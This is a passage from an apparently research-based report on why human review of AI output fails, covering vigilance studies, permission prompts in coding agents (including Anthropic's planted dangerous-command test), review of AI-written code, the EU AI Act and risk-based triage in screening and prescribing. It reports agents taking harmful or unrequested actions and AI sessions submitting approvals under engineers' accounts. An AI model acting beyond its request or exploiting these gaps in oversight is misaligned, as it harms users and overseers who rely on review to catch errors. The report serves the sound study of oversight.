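*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports an experiment in which students and other participants interpreted X-ray images, first alone and then with an AI's verdict and a heat map, a coloured overlay that highlights parts of the image. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among the students). The heat maps therefore did not stop wrong verdicts from misleading people.

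Advice like this would improve average accuracy unless the AI erred about three-quarters of the time. But average accuracy is a poor measure of oversight, because a human check is meant to catch the AI's errors, and when the AI was wrong, people did worse after seeing its answer.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and cadets at the US military academy also gave their own answers to an identification task before seeing the AI's. Wrong advice from the AI persuaded the public to change their answer in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. These figures do not measure how often people caught the AI's errors, because someone who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to switch.

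In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked tables of emissions data that an AI had already filled in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 2,784 people. Participants were less likely to correct an error when doing so took extra work. MPs face a similar imbalance, because objecting to a negative instrument takes more work than letting it pass. An organisation can reduce this imbalance by making it as quick to reject an output as to approve it.

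People with a favourable attitude to AI left more errors in the tables. Those with a less favourable attitude were more accurate overall, but also changed more entries that were already right. Errors in the first three tables made little difference to how people treated the next seven. This is surprising because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites other research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour.

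People may resist wrong advice better if they record their own answer first, but the evidence is only suggestive. In the X-ray study, where participants did this, advice changed accuracy by about 18 points more when it was right than when it was wrong. For Dratsch's radiologists, who did not, the gap was between 37 and 60 points. However, the studies also used different images, participants and advice. A direct test would give the same items to two randomly chosen groups and show only one of them the AI's answer at the start.

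Recording an answer first also means doing the whole task, which uses up most of the time the AI was meant to save. Overloaded reviewers would have time to do this only for a sample. Showing them a confidence score would take much less of their time, but it could help only if the scores were lower for the system's wrong answers than for its right ones.

### Telling tiredness, rarity and lack of expertise apart

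People who discuss weak human review often blame attention in general, but the experiments point to three causes that need different remedies:

| Cause of misses | What makes it worse | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Long work without a break | Breaks and shorter sessions |
| A sensible cut in effort | Rarer defects, or misses that cost the reviewer little | Planted defects, or greater consequences for misses |
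| Lack of expertise | Subtle or unfamiliar defects | Training, specialist reviewers or mechanical tests |

An organisation could find out which cause matters most by planting defects and varying when and how often they appear. Suppose its reviewers catch 50% overall. If they catch 70% in the first hour and 30% in the last, they need breaks. If the time of day makes no difference but they catch 70% in weeks when defects are common, they are missing defects because defects are usually rare. If they catch about half under all conditions, even with unlimited time, they probably cannot recognise the rest.

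The causes can overlap, however. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, people miss rare targets partly because their attention drifts when there is little to find, and not only because they make a reasoned decision to demand more evidence. This drift can look like tiredness even in someone well rested. Motivation also has an influence. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that both factors narrow the gap between miss rates for rare and common targets.

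### Professionals at their own work

Laboratory results may exaggerate how badly human review works in practice. Students who search for letters in exchange for course credit have little reason to care if they miss one, whereas professionals have patients or passengers to protect. Professionals also have colleagues who may check the same item, and they can often take a break.

This objection is largely right about tiredness. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in the English screening programme. Two of the 360 experts in the study examined each woman's images independently, at their own pace. The number of cancers detected did not fall significantly as experts examined up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more. The experts also became faster, and the share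 of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th woman. For half of the women, the two experts worked through the same batch in opposite orders. Both showed the same pattern, so differences between the women cannot explain it.

The result is still consistent with a small decline. The estimated odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% for every five additional women, or about 4% over 100 women, with a confidence interval from a fall of 11% to a rise of 2%. In an earlier Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, the number of cancers detected fell by 5% over the first 100 cases, so the two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest.

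Few other studies have tested for this decline in real work. Baggage screeners who could work for up to 60 minutes did as well as colleagues who stopped after 20. One study of radar operators found a decline and another did not.

Being able to set one's own pace may be important. Parliamentary advisers have some control over the order and speed of their reading, even if they cannot control how many instruments arrive. A person who has to respond to each approval request from an AI agent has less control, and is more like Mackworth's observers in this respect.

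The objection also partly applies to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many studies that detected the bias had recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about. When experts did a task that matched their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent. Dratsch's radiologists are an exception, because wrong advice badly misled them even though they were experts rating mammograms. But they knew that their answers would not harm any patient.

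Radiologists missed more cancers in their normal work, where cancer was rare, than in a laboratory session where it was common. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They spread these over nine months so that only about 1% of the cases contained cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session and missed 12% of the cancers. In that session, they knew that they were in a study, and half of the cases contained cancer.

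All six radiologists found 7 of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, so lack of expertise does not explain the difference. The rarity of cancer in normal work is the most likely cause, but the laboratory session differed in other ways too. If a stricter threshold were the only change, false alarms should have fallen from 27% in the laboratory to about 10% in the hospital. They fell only to 20%, but with just 50 healthy cases, the gap between 10% and 20% could be due to chance.

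Faults in instruments are more common than cancers in mammograms. The Joint Committee reports about one in ten instruments, so its lawyers find faults often enough to keep expecting them. A reviewer of a good AI system may check hundreds of outputs before finding an error, which is closer to the radiologists' situation.

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely plant known cases to check the quality of their screening. The same method would give Parliament's committees an estimate of their catch rate, which they lack. If reviewers found 35 of 50 planted defects, their estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%. A government lawyer could leave out a start date or insert a wrong cross-reference in a draft, provided that somebody corrected the error before the minister signed. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of defect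 that were planted.

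## Human review of AI output in practice

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs programs for a user. Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file, so one person may make dozens of small review decisions in a day. Developers can count how often users approve or refuse these requests. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also planted a dangerous request among the ordinary ones to see who would refuse it. For most other kinds of AI output, researchers have to judge the quality of review from approvals, comments and later repairs, much as they do with Parliament.

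### How often users approve an agent's requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. The later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%, but the two figures may count different prompts, so the approval rate may not have risen. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through by reflex. It notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

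The comparison with plans is weaker than it looks, because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how few requests deserve refusal. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use of its coding agent, Codex, 720 of 10,000 actions would have required interrupting someone for permission. An automatic reviewer refused 7 of these, or about 1%. If requests from Claude Code are similar, users who reject 3% are refusing enough of them, but they may not be refusing the right ones.

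Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous. A user who refuses exactly those approves 99% of requests, and a user who catches only one dangerous request in seven approves 99.9%. An employer who looked at the approval rates would see almost no difference between the two users.

Permission prompts also cover only part of what agents do. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

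### A dangerous command among the ordinary ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. It also tried the same commands on auto mode, an automatic check that can replace the prompts.

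| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so a near-perfect approval rate can coincide with a very low catch rate, at least in these conditions.

The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check behind auto mode. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, or about 5%, which would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. People and software tended to miss the same commands here, contrary to the assumption in the capacity model that they miss different things. People might pay more attention to each request if they saw only the few that software flagged as doubtful, but this comparison cannot show whether they would.

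Anthropic ran the study while preparing to make auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had little to lose because the files were not theirs. Developers may be more careful with their own projects, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness or seeing 50 harmless requests in a row could explain the drop. Part of it also reflects differences between testers if those who click fastest get through the most prompts.

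Evidence from real use suggests the same but is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The harm was also graded by an AI model.

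### What a permission prompt leaves out

Careful attention helps only if the approval prompt contains the information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. These reports cannot show how often such prompts lead to harm, because they leave out sessions that went well.

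For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They found that people understand agents mainly through what they can see, such as changed files and logs, and have a much vaguer idea of the agent's internal workings. How closely people check an agent's work depends on the importance of the task and their trust in the agent, but also on time pressure. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may come from fatigue.

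People outside software also approve much of what an agent proposes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. In the group that set its own rules in advance, about 60% of these extra actions (148) went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. Extra actions were common in this experiment, so rarity cannot explain the approvals. But some participants may have been happy with the extra help, which makes these approvals less clearly mistaken than those in Anthropic's test.

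### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people change their supervision of Claude Code as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they do so more than 40% of the time. They also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between messages from the user.)

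Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it. This is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that they monitor it well. An agent that no longer waits for permission can do more in each turn, so the user has more to interrupt. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The users who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to stay.

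At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. This is some evidence that less intervention can be justified, and stronger evidence than an approval rate could provide, because it includes a measure of the work's quality. It still leaves out mistakes that employees didn't notice.

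The same analysis covers other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people are least involved where mistakes may be hardest to spot. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a million.

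### One company whose code tripled

Software teams normally review a pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code, before they merge it. AI agents created 17 million pull requests in March 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to the podcast AI & I.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one mid-sized software company through a surge in AI-written code. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the goal ten months later, when about 90% of its pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

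| | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the surge, there were 310 after it. The number with no human review rose roughly ninefold, from 11 to about 99, while the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers commented on more pull requests but a much smaller share of the total, as in the capacity model.

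The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention to give, unlike Parliament's committees during Brexit, which reported more instruments as their load rose. Silent approval does not prove that nobody read the change, and about half of all approvals were already silent before the surge. But reviewers seem unlikely to have read twice as many changes just as closely, especially since the changes were larger.

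Reviewers were no laxer with AI-written changes than with others. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and allowed for size, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. The label made little difference to whether a person reviewed a change at all, and review thinned because of the volume of changes.

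The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. So the company lost much of its human review without a visible drop in quality. Perhaps the AI wrote sound code, the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or the old human review had never prevented many such failures. Defects may also be accumulating unnoticed. He et al. rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a gradual decline, since their measures miss incidents and code that has become hard to maintain.

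### Do people wave agents' code through?

Open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, allow a comparison across thousands of teams. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) by AI agents. Many of these came from projects with little review of any kind. In projects where both agents and people contributed, 29% of the agents' pull requests had no recorded review, compared with 35% of the people's.

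Much of that review came from other AI systems. At least one human reviewed about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% of the comments on people's work. A reviewer may give such an instruction after reading the code carefully or instead of doing so.

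*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) counts differently and also finds similar review coverage for agents and people. In the average project, 34.5% of agents' merged pull requests and 30.5% of people's had no human review. Agents' changes went through several times faster and with less discussion per line, although the speed gap was narrowing.

The best evidence that reviewers grow more lenient comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in 2025. These reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

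Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who trusted the code more would still inspect it as thoroughly. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, since good code gives a careful reader less to comment on. The reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer tasks, which would have improved the code they saw. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of code quality over time, so the rise from 28% to 42% could reflect either habit or justified trust.

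A record of human approval can be misleading. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where AI sessions submitted 88 of the approvals credited to the lead developer's account, and agents also helped with approvals from the engineers' accounts. One engineer approved two changes "with one precondition", which was to fix an invalid figure that would otherwise be accepted as valid. The platform recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. Parliament's information paragraph lets reviewers express a position between approval and objection, but a conditional approval also needs a mechanism to enforce the condition.

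### Defects found after the code went in

If agents' code were much worse than people's and reviewers let it through, we would expect later repairs. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later changes that fixed a fault in a specific earlier change. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

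*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used the same collection of 2025 pull requests and found no general disadvantage for AI agents. Within 90 days, projects had reverted (undone) 11.5% of people's changes, 6.1% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by an agent called Devin. Three other agents did not differ significantly from people. However, a change counted as reverted if any later commit (a saved change to the code) touched the same main file and had a message typical of a reversal. Some of these commits probably undid something else, which would explain why the rates are so much higher than those for confirmed fixes.

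*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) finds that projects reverted commits by Claude Code 32% less often than commits by humans. But after adopting Claude Code, 18 of 20 projects used a larger share of their commits to fix bugs. This may be because they had more bugs, or because the agent made old bugs easier to fix.

The same ambiguity affects the higher fix rate for agents. The agent that made the original change also wrote 70% of the confirmed fixes, and an agent that can repair code within hours may fix faults that a busy person would leave. However, Liu (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic checks on 302,600 AI-written commits and found that 22.7% of the tracked problems those commits introduced were still in the latest version of the code. These problems include awkward code as well as errors, so not all of them are serious defects.

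Together, these results suggest that AI-written code in 2025 was neither much worse nor reliably better than human code. They do not show what share of faults the reviewers caught, because later repairs do not include faults that reviewers removed before merging or faults that nobody noticed. The agents have also improved since 2025.

Larger changes deserve particular caution. In Kraishan's data, the median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, and waited 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the other agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that within a project, a change built from ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a confirmed fix. Most other signs visible at approval differed little between changes that later needed a fix and those that did not.

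### Queues that anyone can join

Unlike a company, which can slow its own agents, an open-source project has to deal with whatever strangers send. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of reviewers said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. Low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a major problem for 25.9% and at least a minor problem for 60.7%. These are opinions rather than counts, and people annoyed by such submissions may be more willing to answer a survey about them.

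Some projects have responded by restricting who may submit code. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites the Ghostty terminal project, which automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer has not vouched for. GitHub now lets projects limit how many open pull requests an outsider can have, or turn pull requests off.

These rules take reviewers almost no effort per item, because nobody has to read a submission to apply them. They also reject good repairs from newcomers whom no maintainer knows. A project could estimate how many good repairs it loses this way by reading a random sample of the submissions it closed automatically.

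*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out that a project that turns off pull requests disappears from later samples of them. If the most overloaded projects are the most likely to do this, studies of open-source review will overstate how well projects in general cope.

Academic publishing has used similar limits. Besides its cap on submissions per person, arXiv stopped accepting computer-science review articles and position papers in 2025 unless they had already passed peer review. According to Naito, this followed a surge in submissions that arXiv attributed largely to AI-assisted writing. The rule reduces the work of arXiv's moderators by relying on review by journals and conferences, which have queues of their own.

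Peer reviewers also use AI. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference were written entirely by AI. The steady number of reviews per paper at that conference therefore overstates how much human attention each paper received. AI-written reviews are not necessarily worse, but a conference that counts them as human judgement no longer knows how much human judgement its papers receive.

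Invented references show that some checks are failing. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. Anyone can check whether a cited work exists, so lack of expertise does not explain why reviewers missed them. The figure does not show how often reviewers miss invented references, because it leaves out papers they rejected or corrected for that reason. Software can look up most references, so conferences need not spend reviewers' time on this.

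### When the law requires a human overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include many systems that sort job applications or assess claims for public benefits. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on automated output), disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

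The Act's 2024 text set August 2026 as the start date for its rules on most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to December 2027 at the latest for systems used in areas such as hiring and benefits.

Naito objects that the requirement assumes reviewers have enough capacity to scrutinise what they approve. Anthropic's testers could see the text of every command and refuse it, but most still approved the dangerous one. Overseers could have all the abilities that Article 14 lists and perform just as poorly. Requiring two separate confirmations helps only if the second person often notices what the first missed.

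For a regulator checking compliance, the rate at which reviewers overrule an AI system is as ambiguous as the rate at which they approve its output. Experts in the *EduPanel* experiment caught 44% of the errors planted in an AI system's ratings and objected to 10% of its correct ratings. If officials with the same rates reviewed 1,000 yes-or-no decisions on benefits, 50 of which the AI got wrong, they would overrule 22 of the wrong decisions and 95 of the right ones.

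The officials would leave 28 of the AI's 50 errors in place and add 95 of their own, so the number of wrong decisions would rise from 50 to 123. Their overrule rate of almost 12% would still look like active oversight. These reviewers would reduce the total only if the AI were wrong in more than about 19% of cases. An agency could find out whether review reduces its errors by having a separate panel decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer or the official's.

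### AI in the drafting of legislation

The Cabinet Office, the UK government's central department, said in May 2026 that officials use AI mainly to check and critique drafts of legislation. At the software company, by contrast, AI wrote most of the changes and left people with more to review. A tool that only criticises drafts adds review capacity before the text reaches Parliament.

The pace of new instruments in 2026 has been much the same as in 2025, so there is no sign so far of a surge caused by AI. Faster drafting may not lead to many more instruments, because ministers, consultation and parliamentary time also limit how many can be made. It could make instruments longer, which the annual count would not show.

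Software should be good at finding some of the faults that slipped through during the pandemic, such as a missing start date or two different titles for the same instrument. It would have had more trouble with the employment tribunal fees, where the fault depended on how low-paid workers would respond. A checker that saw only the text of the children-in-care regulations could not have known whom the department had failed to consult.

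To learn whether AI catches errors in practice, departments would need to record each objection it raises and whether a lawyer accepts it. The Joint Committee's reports could then serve as an outside test, because they would identify defects that the AI had missed. It would be encouraging if the committee reported a much smaller share of instruments than the 10% it reported in the 2024–26 session, provided the committee's lawyers had not begun to rely on the same model. If they had, both checks could miss the same defects, and the share could fall even if drafting had not improved.

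## Trials of ways to choose what people review

When reviewers can no longer read everything properly, an organisation needs a rule for allocating their time. Parliament wrote its rules into Acts and has not tested them against each other. Researchers have run such a test in breast screening, with over 100,000 women, and newer rules are now in use for AI prescribing, mathematics and software.

### Risk scores in breast screening

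Sweden screens women aged 40 to 74 for breast cancer every 18 months to two years, and two radiologists normally read each mammogram. They find cancer in about one woman in 200, so nearly all second readings confirm a finding of no cancer. The MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that most need a second reader.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at four sites in southwest Sweden, in which a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the 7.2% that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software failed to score 368 mammograms, which went through ordinary double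 reading, so its failures led to more review.

Transpara also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they had instructions to finish reading the images before turning on the marks.

| | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
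| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The number of false alarms hardly changed, so the radiologists had not simply become more willing to flag scans as suspicious.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The trial set out to show that AI support would not raise this rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, with a 95% confidence interval from 35%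 lower to 18% higher. This rules out an increase of more than 20%, but leaves open whether AI support reduces interval cancers.

Counting interval cancers also leaves out some of the cancers that radiologists missed. The rates in the table work out to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Adding the cancers found at screening gives about 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, and chance would produce a gap this wide only about once in 50 times. Ordinary double reading therefore probably missed several dozen cancers that had still not been found two years later. Some of these will appear at a later screening. Others may grow so slowly that finding them does not benefit the woman, and *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the MASAI analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

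Interval cancers overstate the misses in one respect, because some were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). If the same share applied in Sweden, a competent reader could have caught about 25 of the AI group's 82 interval cancers. Incidents that follow the approval of AI output need a similar second look before anyone counts them against the reviewer.

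The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from triage, because the radiologists in the AI group also had the marks and the scores. The scores may have mattered a good deal. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that an earlier version of what appears to be the same software gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening found in Norway. If it sorted the Swedish women equally well, radiologists found a cancer in about one in 13 of the high-risk mammograms and one in 1,100 of the others. Hernström and colleagues wanted radiologists to know about this difference in risk, so that they would miss fewer cancers in the high-risk group and raise fewer false alarms in the other. The experiments on rare targets suggest that this should work, but also that radiologists are more likely to miss a cancer with a low score, because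 its only reader expects to find nothing.

The software flagged 655 mammograms as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall these women for tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 39% of the women, so they did not defer to the software. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of this work, and the software's lower scores gave them a reason to keep false alarms down.

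Every mammogram in the MASAI trial had at least one human reader, so the trial is not evidence for triage that gives low-risk items no human review. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of that kind of triage, in which an AI system checked people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist looking at the images. The system detected 87.2% of cases among 900 people, so it would miss about one in eight people with the disease.

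Breast screening is also an easy case for a risk score. Every scan is checked for the same thing, cancer, and a biopsy or the passage of time usually shows whether the patient had it. An AI agent's actions have to be checked for many different problems, and a score that ranks the risk of a deleted file well may be useless for spotting a misleading letter.

### Systems that refer their own doubtful cases

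An AI system can also estimate how likely each of its decisions is to be wrong and pass the doubtful ones to a person. If a mistake costs 20 times as much as a review, and a review would catch it, a person should review any decision with more than a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong.

Letting a system choose which decisions people review works only if it can identify the ones likely to be wrong. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions, gets 100 wrong and assigns high confidence to 60 of those. People who review only the cases it refers will never see those 60 errors. To find out how many such errors there are, someone has to review the high-confidence decisions too.

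A pilot in Utah did this for several months. The company Doctronic has used AI since early 2026 to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The system refers a request to a doctor if the case is complex, the information conflicts or there is a safety concern. In the pilot's first phase, doctors also checked every renewal the system recommended. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, which the table shows per 1,000 requests.

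| | Recommended for renewal | Referred to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 720 | 280 |
| Doctors agreed | 655 | 193 |
| First doctor wanted more information | 65 | – |
| Doctors thought the referral overly cautious | – | 87 |

By the first doctors' standard, 258 requests needed a person's attention. The system had referred 193 of them (75%) but not the other 65. A second doctor then looked at the 65 and thought most of them were fine. If only the remaining 22 or so count as mistakes, the system had referred 90% of the requests that needed attention. Referring 28% of all requests at random would have found 28% of those, so the system was much better than chance at choosing requests for doctors to review. It would also have met the threshold in the worked example, where a sift had to place about 56% of the defects in a third of the items.

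The 90% figure is too high, however, because the second doctor looked only at cases where the first had disagreed with the AI. The second opinion could therefore only turn disagreements into agreements. A fair comparison would also send a second doctor some cases where the first had agreed with the AI, and the second doctor might object to a few. The doctors worked for Doctronic and judged information that the AI had gathered. The sample was also small. Utah has begun an outside evaluation.

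These figures test the system's decisions to refer cases, not numerical confidence scores. If the system gave each decision a score, researchers could check whether the 65 renewals that doctors queried had the lowest scores. Referring more of the low-scoring cases would then catch more of those renewals, but no score threshold would help if the 65 had scored as high as the rest.

In ordinary use, the system is also likely to start referring fewer requests to doctors. Doctors see the 87 needless referrals per 1,000 requests and find them annoying, but once they stop checking the renewals the system approves, nobody sees the ones it should have referred. Adam Oskowitz, who runs Doctronic with Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be right for these 87, but if the company adjusts the threshold using only the complaints it hears,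 it will keep moving it towards fewer referrals.

### Random audit of what passed

A random audit supplies the missing information by fully reviewing some of the passed items. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for a version of this, requiring Doctronic to send the state excerpts from a random sample of cases where its AI succeeded and where it did not. Once the early phases end, doctors are to review 5–10% of all renewals each month.

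A fixed percentage is a poor way to set the size of an audit. At 200 renewals a month, 10% gives 20 reviews, and finding no errors in them is consistent with an error rate of up to 14%. At 200,000 a month, even 5% gives 10,000 reviews, far more than are needed for most purposes. Reviewing a fixed number each month would avoid both problems.

An audit should also cover the items that look safest. Suppose 1,000 items have medium risk scores and 9,000 have low ones, and auditors review 200 from each group. They find 10 defects in the medium-risk sample and 2 in the low-risk sample. That suggests about 50 defects among all the medium-risk items and 90 among all the low-risk ones. Most of the missed defects would be in the low-risk group, despite its lower defect rate, because it is nine times as large. Auditors who reviewed only the medium-risk items would not learn this.

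A score can seem to improve when it is tested only on defects that people already catch. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the software on Norwegian breast screening data. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older one. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the share hardly changed, going from 45.0% to 44.5%.

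Following up the women served the same purpose as a random audit, because it found interval cancers whatever score a mammogram had received. Most of the Swiss interval cancers had left no visible sign at screening, so nobody should expect any score to identify them all, which makes the 45% less discouraging.

A hospital score for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did worse. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, hospitals were already using it when independent researchers compared its scores with what happened to patients. In a random pair of patients, one with sepsis and one without, the patient with sepsis would have the higher score only 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Routine use had not revealed the problem. Staff learn about false alarms when they respond to alerts, but when a patient deteriorates without an alert, they have no obvious sign that the score missed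 a case. The researchers found the problem because they had outcomes for patients with low scores as well as high ones.

Neither case tested whether an organisation that runs regular audits has fewer defects than one that does not. They support the narrower claim that a score's failures can go unnoticed until someone examines the items it passed. Auditors may also miss the same problems as the people who wrote the rules for passing items.

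### Review that loosens after a good record

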